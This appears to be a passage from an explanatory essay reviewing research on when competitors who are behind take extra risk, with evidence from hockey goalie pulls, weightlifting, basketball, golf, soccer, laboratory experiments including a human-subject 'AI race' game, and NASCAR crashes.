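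Pulling the goalie works about as often as the model predicts. At Asness and Brown's rates, a team that does so has a 12% chance of scoring next with 1:13 left and a 15% chance with 1:37 left. In Hall's data, teams one goal down tied the game 13.5% of the time in 2013–14 and 18.1% of the time in 2021. Over seven seasons, teams came back from two goals down in only about 1% of games, 25 in all, and never from three down.

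### Why they wait

Asness and Brown suggest that coaches are rewarded for looking competent, which is not quite the same as winning. A coach who is 2–0 down, pulls his goalkeeper with ten minutes left and loses 5–0 will face harsh criticism. One who waits until the last minute and loses 2–1 can say that his players worked hard and were unlucky. The early move might have been the better decision, but people can see that it failed and will blame the coach, while nobody can see the equaliser that a cautious coach's team might have scored if he had acted sooner.

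In April 2009, Patrick Roy, one of hockey's greatest goalkeepers, was coaching a junior team that trailed 3–0 with about 12 minutes left. When penalties left the opponent two skaters short, Roy pulled his goalkeeper. The opponent scored into the empty net within half a minute and won 4–1. Some fans called the decision "stupid" on the radio that night. Beaudoin and Swartz simulated the same position with NHL scoring rates and found that Roy's approach earned 0.081 points on average, against 0.066 for the conventional one.

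Pulling the goalie still angers some fans. Newland (2026) wrote *Yes, The Blue Jackets Should Keep Pulling Their Goalie* in reply to Columbus fans who wanted the coach to stop. The team had pulled its goalkeeper 18 times that season, scoring twice and conceding ten goals.

Those fans judged the move by goals when they should have judged it by points, and others make the same mistake. Deseret News describes it as usually doing "more harm than good", in an article that goes on to explain why experts favour it. Urban Affairs makes the fullest case against it. In 70 games involving the Oilers, trailing teams conceded about four times as many goals as they scored while their goalkeeper was off the ice, and they drew level only four times, or 6% of the time.

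But nearly all of those teams were going to lose anyway, so they should be compared with teams that keep their goalkeeper in. The net was empty for an average of 84 seconds. In that time, a team one goal down with its goalkeeper on the ice has about a 5% chance of scoring next. If it is two goals down, its chance of drawing level is close to zero, and some of the 70 games involved two-goal deficits. Four successes are too few to show whether the 6% success rate is better than that of teams that keep their goalkeeper in.

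Coaches themselves seem less likely to make this mistake. Jared Bednar, who coached Colorado to the 2022 final, told The Spokesman-Review that teams which lose by three "might as well lose by four". But a coach who understands the standings may still worry that fans, journalists and his employer will judge him by the final score. In that case, their confusion about goals is part of why blame harms him.

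Hockey Graphs found that from December onwards, teams within two points of a playoff place did not pull their goalkeepers earlier than other teams. In Asness and Brown's model, the best time to pull the goalkeeper doesn't depend on how much a point is worth, so a coach who cared only about points would pull at the same time whatever the stakes. A coach who weighed points against embarrassment should become bolder when points matter more, unless the embarrassment grows too. The result is therefore mild evidence against the blame explanation, or at least against a simple version of it.

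Hockey Graphs also found no strong relation between a team's attacking ability and when it pulled its goalkeeper. Teams with a more dangerous extra attacker ought to act sooner, so this suggests that coaches follow a shared custom more than their own calculations. Blame would help to keep such a custom in place, since Asness and Brown note that people judge a risky decision against the norm. Coaches pulled the goalkeeper at some point in 98% of games in which their team trailed during the last two minutes, so no one gets blamed for doing it with a minute left. How fast the norm changes then depends on the few coaches who are secure or stubborn enough to pull the goalkeeper earlier. Bednar credits Roy, who coached Colorado from 2013 to 2016, with being among the first to do so.

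But slow learning would produce the same gradual drift. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to compare coaches whose jobs are safe with coaches close to dismissal, and none of these studies does that.

Coaches also have reasons that the models leave out. Players tire after less than a minute on the ice, and Dave Hakstol of the Seattle Kraken told The Spokesman-Review that pulling the goalie earlier requires a stronger second group of attackers. His team tried this during a losing run in 2021 and conceded seven goals from nine attempts into an empty net. Lambert says that coaches often wait until their team has settled in the opponent's end. If so, the measured scoring rates come from favourable moments with the best players on the ice, and a coach who pulled the goalie two minutes earlier should expect worse rates. Even so, Asness and Brown calculate that the attacking team's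 rate would have to fall by 60% before waiting until the last minute became roughly the best choice. The drop needed would be smaller if opponents really do score at nearly 6%.

Trailing coaches have therefore probably taken too little risk for decades, even though pulling the goalie was legal, familiar and risked almost no points in the standings. Concern for reputation can discourage a coach from taking risks, much as the risk of dismissal discourages some fund managers. Anyone who predicts that a trailing competitor will gamble because it improves her chances is assuming that she cares only about the score.

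Hockey is also unusual in how little a failed gamble affects anyone else. The coach's team concedes another goal in a game it was already losing, and the opponents, if anything, benefit. Daily Faceoff calculates that Tampa Bay's Nikita Kucherov would have lost the 2023–24 scoring title to Colorado's Nathan MacKinnon without the 14 points he earned while opponents' nets were empty.

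## Athletes' risk choices at different ranks

Economists can use sports with many competitors to test the catch-up formula's prediction that extra risk helps most when the gap is neither tiny nor hopeless. A hockey team can only be ahead of its opponent, level or behind, but an athlete in these sports can be second, sixth or twentieth, and can often take slightly more or less risk.

Weightlifting is an especially good test because it separates the risk an athlete intends to take from how well she performs, while a fund's returns mix the two. Each lifter gets three attempts at the snatch and three at the clean and jerk, and her rank depends on the sum of her heaviest successful lift in each. Before every attempt, she publicly announces the weight she will try. A heavier weight adds more to her score if she lifts it, but she is also more likely to fail, so her announcement shows how much risk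 she intends to take.

### The weights that lifters announce

Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, analysed 41,550 weightlifting attempts by 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. They estimated how a lifter's interim rank affected the weight she announced for her next attempt, allowing for the weight and result of her previous one. They could compare each athlete with herself at different moments of the same competition because a lifter's best and worst interim ranks were more than six places apart on average.

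| Rank before the attempt | Extra weight announced, compared with first place |
| --- | --- |
| Second | 0.40 kg |
| Third | 0.50 kg |
| Fourth | 0.74 kg |
| Sixth | 0.89 kg |
| Eighth | 0.81 kg |
| Tenth | 0.77 kg |
| Thirteenth | 0.56 kg |

Risk rises from first place to sixth and then falls. The two largest changes between neighbouring ranks are from first to second and from third to fourth. Unlike the lifter in second, the leader has no higher place to gain. The lifter in fourth is one place away from a medal, while the lifter in third already has one to protect. Both changes suggest that lifters respond to the prizes and not just to the feeling of being behind.

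The table probably understates the effect. A lifter's rank depends partly on her own earlier choices, which biases this kind of comparison. When Genakos and Pagliero corrected for this bias, a lifter in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than she would have in first, or at least half the usual increase between attempts. Lifters in eleventh to fifteenth place announced about as much as leaders.

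Distance to rivals mattered as well as rank. Compared with lifters who had close rivals both above and below them, as most do, those close to the rival above but far from the rival below announced 1.2 kg more, and those far from the rival above but close to the rival below announced 1.2 kg less.

The risk added by an extra 1.8 kg is harder to estimate. Genakos and Pagliero estimate that each additional kilogram lowers the chance of success by 1.2 percentage points, so 1.8 kg would lower it by only about 2 points. But that figure is an average and must be too low near a lifter's limit. It would imply that a lifter with a 50% chance of beating her best by 3 kg has a 27% chance of beating it by 22 kg. From one attempt to the next, the average weight rises by about 3 kg and the success rate falls by about 20 points, or 7 points per kilogram, though tiredness must explain some of that drop. An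 extra 1.8 kg probably reduces the chance of success by between 2 and 12 points.

### Lifting worse near the top

Lifters also performed worse when they were closer to first place. At the same announced weight, a lifter in sixth place was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than a lifter in first. An earlier version of the study, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments* (2009), put the difference between first and tenth place at more than 30%. The corrected 2012 estimates imply a difference of about 20 percentage points.

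Genakos and Pagliero think psychological pressure is the most likely explanation for the effect of rank. Success rates at a given weight were about 13 percentage points lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships, and about 14 percentage points lower when many rivals had similar scores. The effect of rank remained after they controlled for the weight an athlete had already attempted and the number of places a successful lift would gain. They found similar results among competitive divers.

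Heavier weights may partly explain why weightlifters at the top of the ranking fail more often. A lifter often reaches the top after a successful lift, and the rules then require her to add at least a kilogram for her next attempt. If the added weight reduces her chance of success more than the model assumes, some failures that look like nerves are due to the heavier weight.

If leaders do lift worse, the lighter weights they announce are harder to interpret. A coach who expects a leader to lift poorly has a reason to choose a lighter bar even if he doesn't care about protecting her lead.

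### Pressure from the rivals on either side

*Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) examines how lifters respond to the rivals directly above and below them. It uses about 247,000 entries in amateur bench press competitions with no prize money. Each lifter has three attempts, and only the heaviest successful one counts.

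Nishihata and Otani's study relies on the order in which lifters learn their rivals' planned weights. A lifter must declare her next weight within about a minute of finishing an attempt. By then she knows what the rival just below her has declared, but she has to guess what the rival just above will try. The rival below declared before the lifter's next attempt, so that choice cannot be a response to her form in it. Nishihata and Otani measured risk as the difference between the weight a lifter attempted and her personal best.

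By one study's estimates, a weightlifter adds about 4.5 kg to her second attempt and 4.1 kg to her third if the rival above her is likely to try 10 kg more than her best lift of the day, compared with a lifter whose rival is likely only to match her best. If the rival below declares 10 kg more than her best, she adds only 1.1 kg and 0.6 kg. Lifters therefore take more risk both to catch a rival and to hold one off, but the rival above has a much larger effect. The model assumes that the effect grows linearly with the gap, so it cannot show whether lifters give up on rivals who are far ahead, as they seem to.

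On the third attempt, lifters were about 3 percentage points more likely to succeed if a rival had passed them and they needed the lift to regain their place. They were 3 to 4 points less likely to succeed if the lift would have moved them past the rival ranked above them. Nerves may explain this, but an attempt that would overtake a rival is also heavier than one that would not, and in the model, ten extra kilograms reduce the chance of success by only about one point.

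Nishihata and Otani then simulated competitions without pressure from rivals. In one version lifters committed to all their weights in advance, in another they could not see their rivals' weights or results once the competition had begun, and a third combined the two. Lifters generally chose lighter weights, and most had a lower expected result, though some had a higher one.

These simulations calculate a lifter's expected result by multiplying the weight attempted by the chance of lifting it, which exaggerates the effect of a failed attempt. Suppose a lifter already has 138 kg and attempts 142 kg. If her chance of success falls by 3 points, the expected result falls by 4.3 kg. But a lifter who fails keeps her 138 kg, so her average final result falls by only 0.12 kg. The simulations are therefore better evidence that rivals make lifters bolder than that rivals make them lift more.

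### Three-point shots

A basketball team can adjust its risk with each shot. A long-range shot earns three points instead of two but misses more often. If a team makes half of its two-point shots and a third of its three-point shots, each type of shot earns one point on average, but the three-pointer has twice the variance. Goldman and Rao argue in *Live by the Three, Die by the Three?* that a team should ignore this difference early in a game and maximise its expected points. As time runs out, the trailing team should value the extra variance more and more, while the leader should avoid it.

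*Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments* (Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann, 2010; journal version 2013) tested whether teams took more risk when behind, using the 2007–08 NBA season. Trailing teams took a larger share of their shots from three-point range. This was inefficient in the vast majority of cases, and it improved a team's chance of winning only if the team was far behind.

The catch-up formula suggests why. Suppose each team has ten possessions left, about five minutes of play, and the leading team takes only two-point shots and makes half of them. The trailing team can do the same or take only threes. Defenders who expect threes will guard against them, so the last column uses a slightly lower three-point accuracy.

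| Deficit | Only twos | Only threes, making 33.3% | Only threes, making 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| 10 points | 1.3% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

(Figures are the trailing team's approximate chance of finishing ahead.)

The drop in accuracy lowers the team's score by one point over ten possessions. This makes three-point shots a mistake for a team 3 points behind, but not for a team 10 points behind.

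A team that is two points behind on the last shot of a game can have good reason to try a three-pointer. A two-pointer has a 50% chance of going in and would only force overtime, which the team has an even chance of winning, so its total chance of winning is 25%. A three-pointer wins the game immediately a third of the time. Marginal Revolution's *Gender Differences in Risk-Taking* (2016) quotes Böheim, Freudenthaler and Lackner's finding that NBA teams took more risk towards the end of a game when a successful gamble could win it, while teams in the women's league took less. The difference grew as time ran out.

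Men's teams did not take more risk when a failed gamble could cost them the whole tournament. The chance of winning alone does not easily explain this, since a trailing team that plays safe and loses is also eliminated. One possible explanation is fear of blame, which may also be why hockey coaches wait.

### Match-play golf

In most professional golf tournaments, players add up their strokes over four days, so one terrible hole can ruin a player's tournament. In *Risk-taking dynamics in tournaments*, McFall and Rotthoff (2020) studied ten years of second shots on par-five holes, where a golfer often has to choose between a risky shot and a cautious one.

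In match-play golf, the player who takes fewer strokes wins the hole, and the player who wins more holes wins the match. This limits the damage from a failed gamble, because a player who hits two balls into the water loses one hole, just as he would if he lost it by a single stroke. Ozbeklik and Smith (2017), in *Risk taking in competition*, used data from 579 professional matches with over 18,000 holes, played between 2003 and 2013, to test how a player's risk-taking depends on whether he is ahead or behind, how many holes remain, and how the two players differ in ability.

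Those tests concern when golfers take risks. Whether a risk improves the chance of winning depends on the state of the match. Suppose the opponent makes par on every hole. Playing safe gives a golfer a 10% chance of winning each hole and a 10% chance of losing it. Attacking raises those chances to 25% and 40%.

A golfer who is two holes down with two to play must win both to force extra holes. His chance of winning both is 1% if he plays safe and about 6% if he attacks. If the match is level with two holes left, attacking lowers his chance of winning from 50% to about 40%, counting a tied match as half a win.

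### A null result in soccer

Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, found almost no sign that trailing teams gamble. They studied 573 knock-out contests in European club soccer between 1955 and 2009. Each contest had two games, one at each team's ground, and the team with more total goals usually went through. A random draw decided which team hosted first. The home side won 53% of first games and lost 21%, so the team hosting second was more likely to enter that game behind, for a reason unrelated to its ability.

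If trailing teams took more risks, second games should have fewer draws and more goals, especially after a one-sided first game. The proportions of home wins, draws and away wins were almost identical in first and second games. The average number of goals rose from 2.48 to 2.70, an increase Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach consider negligible. The margin in the first game did not predict the number of goals in the second.

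They also tested whether taking an early lead gave a team an advantage, since it might encourage that team and discourage the other. The team that played at home second won 51.8% of contests, which is not significantly different from half. They later predicted a third effect, sabotage by the leading team, and found no support for that either.

Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach suggest that the leading team copies the trailing team's risks. Copying protects a lead only if the outcomes of the two teams' risks are positively correlated, and it is hard to see why they would be in soccer. If both teams attack, both are more likely to score, but nothing makes one team score when the other does.

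Goals may be a poor measure of risk. If one team attacks and the other defends in response, the total number of goals may not change, and a team that attacks only in the last ten minutes will barely affect it. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach cite Grund and Gürtler (2005), who found that coaches of losing teams in the German league did replace defenders with attackers, although this did not help. A substitution shows what the coach intended, much as a lifter's announcement does. The null result is therefore stronger evidence that trailing teams' gambles rarely change results than that these teams don't gamble.

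### Separating rank from ability

The random draw solves a problem in the other studies. Weaker competitors are behind more often, and they may also differ in temperament or have fewer safe ways to score. These differences could make trailing competitors gamble more even if being behind has no effect on risk-taking.

In soccer, differences in team quality can account for most of what looks like a benefit of playing from behind. Page and Page (2007) found that the team playing the second game at home won 55% of two-game contests. But their sample included qualifying rounds, in which the rules give the better team the second game at home. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach used only rounds with a random draw, and most of the advantage disappeared.

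Better athletes are usually near the top and also lift better, so Genakos and Pagliero compared each lifter with herself. Their result on performance depends on this method, because a looser comparison found no reliable link between rank and success. Announcements showed the same rise and fall even with looser controls. However, comparing a lifter with herself cannot account for changes in her form between attempts.

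Nishihata and Otani measured each attempt against the lifter's personal best. An old record may overstate what a lifter can do now, so they repeated the analysis using her best result from the previous twelve months and found that rivals had much the same effect.

Long jumpers face a choice similar to a lifter's, because taking off closer to the line gains distance but risks a foul. In *Interim rank and risk-taking* (2024), Emerson and Hill used data from World Championships and Olympics from 2005 to 2017 to compare a jumper's rank with her rivals' results so far, her own ability and her rivals' abilities. For example, a jumper in fifth place is behind if she usually wins but ahead if she usually finishes tenth. Each comparison mattered in some situations, and rank affected men and women differently. Emerson and Hill's *Dynamic tournaments and performance* (2025) studies performance in the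 same sport.

In match-play golf, Ozbeklik and Smith treated the difference in ability between the two players as a separate influence on risk. Grund and colleagues used the score during the game to account for differences between basketball teams, which is a weaker solution because a team 15 points behind may be either the weaker team or a good team having a bad night. The defence also affects how many three-point shots a team takes, since a leading team may protect the area near the basket and leave long-range shooters open.

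### Just behind or far behind

The best evidence that athletes who are just behind take more risk comes from weightlifting, where risk peaks at sixth place and falls back to the leader's level by about fifteenth. Lifters further down have little to gain. A successful lift moves an athlete in tenth place up 1.6 places on average, which leaves her far from a medal. Bench pressers also respond to the rival ranked just above them. On the second attempt, a 10 kg gap to that rival adds about 4.6 kg to a man's attempt and 2.6 kg to a woman's.

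Being far behind means different things in basketball and weightlifting, so the finding that extra threes helped only teams that were far behind only seems to contradict the weightlifting results. A basketball team that trails by 10 points with five minutes left has a small chance of winning, which a wider spread of possible scores can more than double. A lifter in fifteenth place may need 30 kg more to win a medal, so announcing an extra 2 kg barely improves her chances. Relative to how much each competitor's result can vary, the basketball team's deficit is closer to that of the lifter in sixth place than to that of the one in fifteenth.

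Competitors who are slightly behind are the hardest to predict. Basketball teams with small deficits often took extra risks that lowered their chance of winning, while hockey coaches have usually delayed a gamble that would have helped their team.

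## Experiments that assign people a rank

Experimenters can remove the prize and see whether trailing competitors still take risks. They also control what participants know about each other's results and which risks are available, and they can use games of luck, in which rank depends little on ability.

### When leaders copy

In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied a simple contest in which two players choose at the same time between a safe strategy and a risky one, and one of them may already have a lead. The researchers worked out what each player should do for every degree of correlation between the two risky results, then had people play the game in a laboratory.

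Under the catch-up formula, a leader may do better by copying a rival's gamble than by playing safe if the two results are closely correlated. When both gambles have an average of zero and the same spread, copying is better only if the correlation is above one half.

Nieken and Sliwka report that participants mostly behaved as the model predicted. According to the summary in Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler's *Rank matters* (2014), leaders tended to play safe when the gambles were independent and might imitate the trailing player when the gambles were correlated.

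### A race between two companies

Contests that last several rounds let players respond to what their rivals have just done. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company racing to develop a technology, and in every round both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time.

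In each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If the two players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

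Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer it. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The table gives one player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

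| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Unsafe once, rival always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Safe once, rival always Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 17 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 | 17 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 | 17 |

A single Unsafe move is enough to beat a cautious rival, and it is worth making at every level of risk. If both players always choose Unsafe and the maximum risk is 90%, each would do better by losing narrowly, because a loser cannot suffer a setback.

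These rules give a trailing player much more reason than a leader to choose Unsafe. She can catch up only by choosing Unsafe while the leader chooses Safe, and if she fails to catch up, her Unsafe moves don't lower her payoff. For a leader who goes on to win, each extra Unsafe move earns 1.4 points but lowers the expected payoff by about 1 point when the maximum is 10%, 7 points when it is 60% and 11 points when it is 90%. Unsafe always makes a player faster, and the uncertainty is over whether she will keep the prize, so it differs from the gambles that the catch-up formula describes.

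### What the racers did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs. They registered two hypotheses before collecting data: that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's taste for risk would affect how often she chose Unsafe. They found support for neither. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. The researchers had measured taste for risk by offering each player six options, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70, and these choices did not predict behaviour in the race.

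The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the maximum risk had no significant effect from the second round onwards.

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers devised after seeing their hypotheses fail. They estimated how a player's lead or deficit affected her next choice, allowing the effect to depend on what both players did in the previous round. The table applies their estimates to a player who would choose Unsafe half the time if the race were tied.

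| Previous round | Chance of Unsafe, one step behind | Chance of Unsafe, one step ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both chose Safe | 57% | 43% |
| She chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | 52% | 48% |
| She chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | 46% | 54% |
| Both chose Unsafe | 45% | 55% |

Only the first row clearly fits the title. Its coefficient is −0.296 with a p-value of 0.048, so a result at least this strong would appear about one time in twenty if position had no effect. The model includes the player's choice in the first round. Without that choice in the model, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). In the last two rows, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. In a simpler model that gives position the same effect whatever happened in the previous round, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but not significantly so.

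These estimates may hide an effect of falling behind, because players who like choosing Unsafe tend to get ahead by doing so, which makes leaders look more willing to take risks. Genakos and Pagliero dealt with a similar problem in weightlifting by comparing each athlete with herself, but Fernández Domingos and Han controlled only for the first move and personal characteristics. A cleaner test would randomly assign some players to start half a step behind.

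The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. In the simpler model, a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time did so 70% of the time if her rival had just chosen it. In the model behind the table, the figure is 65% if she had chosen Safe herself and the race was level. The effect is weaker in the preregistered regression, which allows some pairs to be generally bolder than others. There, the rival's move raises the figure from 50% to only 57% (p = 0.057). The strongest predictor in that model is the player's own last move, and players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again.

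In this game, it is hard to tell whether a player is responding to a rival's choice or is afraid of falling behind. When one player chooses Safe and the other Unsafe, the first loses half a step, so she may choose Unsafe next time to stop the gap growing. But people also copy risky choices when they have no good reason to. Eriksen and Kvaløy ran laboratory tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk, and found that the previous winner's decision strongly affected how much risk competitors took in the next round.

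Fernández Domingos and Han also modeled how strategies spread through a population when people imitate those who earn more. Of the model's four strategies, one always chooses Safe and one always chooses Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. The model reproduces the general pattern across the three levels of risk, but none of its strategies depends on who is ahead. The researchers treat the copying strategies as a rough substitute for responses to the gap.

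The title therefore overstates the evidence, because "drives" implies a cause and Fernández Domingos and Han describe their estimates as associations from exploratory analysis. A title about matching a rival's last move would have fitted the results better. Fernández Domingos and Han also acknowledge that a setback in their game hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas many real safety failures harm other people.

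### Which gambles trailing players choose

In the race, rank decided who won the prize, so the experiment can't tell us whether people would respond to their rank without one. Dijk and colleagues tested this with 180 students at the University of Gothenburg, in groups of ten. Each student started with 15,000 tokens and bought 100 lotteries in each of twelve rounds. All the lotteries had an average result of zero, and there were three types:

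- A long shot lost 15 tokens five times out of six and won 75 otherwise.
- A coin flip won or lost 20 tokens.
- A steady lottery won 15 tokens five times out of six and lost 75 otherwise.

The long shot and the steady lottery have the same standard deviation, but the long shot suits a student who is far behind, and the steady lottery suits one who is ahead. Suppose one round remains. A student who trails by 5,000 tokens can gain that much only with long shots, which would win her 7,500 tokens one time in six if she bought nothing else. If a student leads by 1,000 tokens and his rival buys only coin flips, he stays ahead 83% of the time with steady lotteries and 75% of the time with coin flips.

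A third of the students earned money according to their final tokens and saw only their own results. Another third earned money the same way but could see everyone's tokens and their own rank. The last third earned money only for their rank, from 500 Swedish kronor (about €55) for first place down to nothing for sixth and below. The table compares students in last place with those in first.

| What students saw and earned | Long shots (per 100 lotteries) | Steady lotteries (per 100 lotteries) |
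| --- | --- | --- |
| Own results only, paid for tokens | −6 | −5 |
| Ranking, paid for tokens | +18 | −27 |
| Ranking, paid for rank | +23 | −17 |

The figures in the first row are not significantly different from zero. When students could see the ranking, those at the bottom switched from lotteries with steady payoffs to ones with a small chance of a large payoff, whether or not rank affected their pay. Some of these differences grew in the last three rounds, as one would expect with little time left.

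A student who switches from steady lotteries to long shots does not change the standard deviation of her results, so an economist who looked only at volatility would miss the switch. Dijk and colleagues note that Lin (2011) found a similar preference for long shots among real fund managers who were behind.

The students did not use correlation to their advantage. Every lottery came in two versions, one with a single die roll for the whole group and one with a separate roll for each student. Leaders should have preferred the shared roll, which tends to move everyone together, and trailing students should have preferred the separate one. Instead, leaders and trailing students both split their purchases about evenly between the two versions. Copying is probably easier in Nieken and Sliwka's game, which has one rival and two strategies, than in a group of ten, where each student sees the others'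 tokens but has to guess which lotteries they hold.

### A ranking with no money attached

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, measured spread directly. They took a mobile laboratory to 204 finance professionals, including traders, fund managers and private bankers, who had worked in the industry for 11 years on average. To compare them with students, they also ran the experiment with 432 students in Innsbruck, at a third of the stakes.

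Each professional started with €90 and made eight investment decisions. A safe asset returned 1.5% per period, and a risky one returned 3.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9%. Participants could borrow to put up to 200% of their money in the risky asset. Some saw no ranking, while others saw an anonymous ranking of the six people in their group after each period, which did not affect their pay. In a third condition, the top three shared the whole group's money in the proportions 3:2:1, and the bottom three got nothing.

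| | Professionals | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share in the risky asset, no ranking | 88% | 74% |
| Average share, unpaid ranking | 104% | 77% |
| Average share, paid ranking | 111% | 105% |
| Change per place lower, no ranking | −2.8 points | +1.0 points |
| Change per place lower, unpaid ranking | +5.7 points | +1.6 points |
| Change per place lower, paid ranking | +7.8 points | +10.5 points |

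Among professionals who saw a ranking that did not affect their pay, the leader put 95% of his money in the risky asset, while those in the bottom three places put in 116% to 120%. This made the spread of their possible returns about a quarter wider than the leader's. The estimated difference among real fund managers is much smaller, about 6% of average volatility in rising markets.

In the condition without a ranking, Kirchler and colleagues still calculated each participant's rank but did not show it, and these hidden ranks had no significant effect on risk. If a statistical artefact such as sorting bias had produced the link between rank and risk, the link should have appeared there too. Participants in every condition took more risk after losing money, much as the Chicago traders did after a bad morning. The regressions control for each participant's own returns, so the effect of rank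 is in addition to any urge to win back losses.

The risky asset paid more on average, so a professional who raised her investment in it from 88% to 104% also raised her expected earnings slightly. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether she would accept a lower average to improve her rank, as a hockey coach does when he pulls his goalkeeper.

Students reacted strongly to the ranking only when it decided their pay. Kirchler and colleagues attribute the contrast with professionals to how much each group cares about winning. Professionals rated the importance of being the best at what they do at 5.6 on average on a seven-point scale, and students rated it at 4.8. Professionals who rated it one point higher invested about 10 percentage points more in the risky asset, while students' ratings were unrelated to how much they invested in it. The professionals may have been more competitive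 before they entered finance, or become so by working in it.

The contrast between professionals and students is weaker than it looks. Only 48 professionals played without a ranking, so the unpaid ranking could plausibly have raised their average risk by anywhere from almost nothing to 38 points. By the published estimates, the ranking raised professionals' average risk by 13 points more than students', a difference that chance alone could easily produce. There is stronger evidence that the two groups responded differently to each place in the ranking, with a p-value of about 0.06.

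### Who responds to rank alone

The Gothenburg students responded to an unpaid ranking, while the Innsbruck students did not, possibly because they faced different decisions. Gothenburg students could respond by swapping one lottery for another with the same average and standard deviation, whereas Innsbruck students had to put more of their money at stake. An unpaid ranking may change which gamble students choose but not how much they are willing to lose.

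Other experiments suggest that the response to rank also depends on how people learn it and where it comes from. *Winners and losers in investment competition* (2024) describes a competition with a bonus in which people took more risk after dropping in the ranking and less after rising, whatever their rank. Krull, Pelster and Steinorth ran experiments in which participants had different amounts of money. In their 2022 paper, they found that the source of a ranking affects risk-taking, and in their 2024 version, that the amounts themselves mattered more than an explicit ranking. People may therefore be reacting to how much richer others are rather than to their own rank.

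People who are behind take more risk in some experiments and less in others. Dijk and colleagues cite an experiment by Linde and Sonnemans (2012), in which people chose a risky option less often when another participant was receiving a large payoff than when the other was receiving a small one. Among students competing for money, Kuziemko and colleagues (2015) found that those in last place took significantly more risk than those higher up.

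Dijk and colleagues and Kirchler and colleagues both suggest that limiting bonuses may do little to reduce risk-taking in finance while people can still compare their results. Their experiments support this only at small stakes. Among professionals, paying by rank raised average risk by a further 7 points, which could be chance, but the data are also compatible with an increase of 20. Kirchler and colleagues accept that larger payments might change the result, and some fund managers can earn bonuses of three times their salary.

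Rank alone probably leads some people to take more risk. The best evidence comes from finance professionals who are behind and care about being the best. The evidence from students is mixed when no money is involved and much stronger when rank decides their pay.

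## When the added risk falls on other people

A racing driver's failed gamble can injure someone else, whereas in the laboratory contests it hurt only the person who took it. A driver who is behind can try to catch up by making fewer pit stops than his rivals, which is riskier but legal. He can force his car into a gap that may be too narrow, which endangers the driver alongside. Or he can fit an illegal engine part. These categories overlap, because a dangerous overtaking move may be legal and an illegal part may endanger nobody.

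The catch-up formula applies directly to the pit stops, because they change the spread of the driver's own result. It needs some adapting before it applies to cheating or danger.

### When cheating pays

Suppose Ann can cheat in a way that adds half a point to her score, or sabotage Ben in a way that takes half a point from his. Either one raises m, her average gain on Ben, by half a point and leaves the spread unchanged. The table shows the change in Ann's chance of winning, in percentage points, when the spread is 1. In the last column, officials have a 20% chance of catching and disqualifying her.

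| Ann's position | Nobody checks | Officials may disqualify her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points behind | +4.4 | +3.1 |
| 1 point behind | +15.0 | +8.8 |
| Level | +19.1 | +5.3 |
| 1 point ahead | +9.2 | −9.5 |
| 2 points ahead | +1.7 | −18.2 |

If nobody checks for cheating, it helps Ann most when she and Ben are level. It helps her more when she is one point behind than when she is one point ahead, but a leader with a small lead still has more reason to cheat than a competitor who trails by two points.

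The threat of disqualification deters leaders much more than trailing competitors, because leaders would probably win without cheating and trailing competitors would probably lose. The argument that trailing competitors will cheat therefore holds only if the penalty is little worse than losing. A long ban would deter them too, much as the fear of being fired restrains some fund managers.

Dangerous driving is different because a collision can put both cars out of the race. Suppose Ben leads Ann by five championship points before the last race. If they collide and neither finishes, Ben is champion. Ann has more reason to try a risky pass, but Ben has less reason to get out of her way. We can't tell from the theory which of them will cause more crashes.

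### Drivers with a place to defend

Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, studied crashes between 1990 and 2003 in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. They focused on crowding from below, the number of competitors who could overtake a driver in the standings. Two drivers in tenth place, equally far from ninth, face different crowding if one has a single rival within reach behind him and the other has six.

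Crowding from lower-ranked rivals affected drivers' risk-taking more than the chance to move up did, and its effect was strongest once the standings had settled. The danger therefore rose mainly for drivers with a place to defend. Amateur bench pressers, by contrast, responded more to the rival above them than to the one below.

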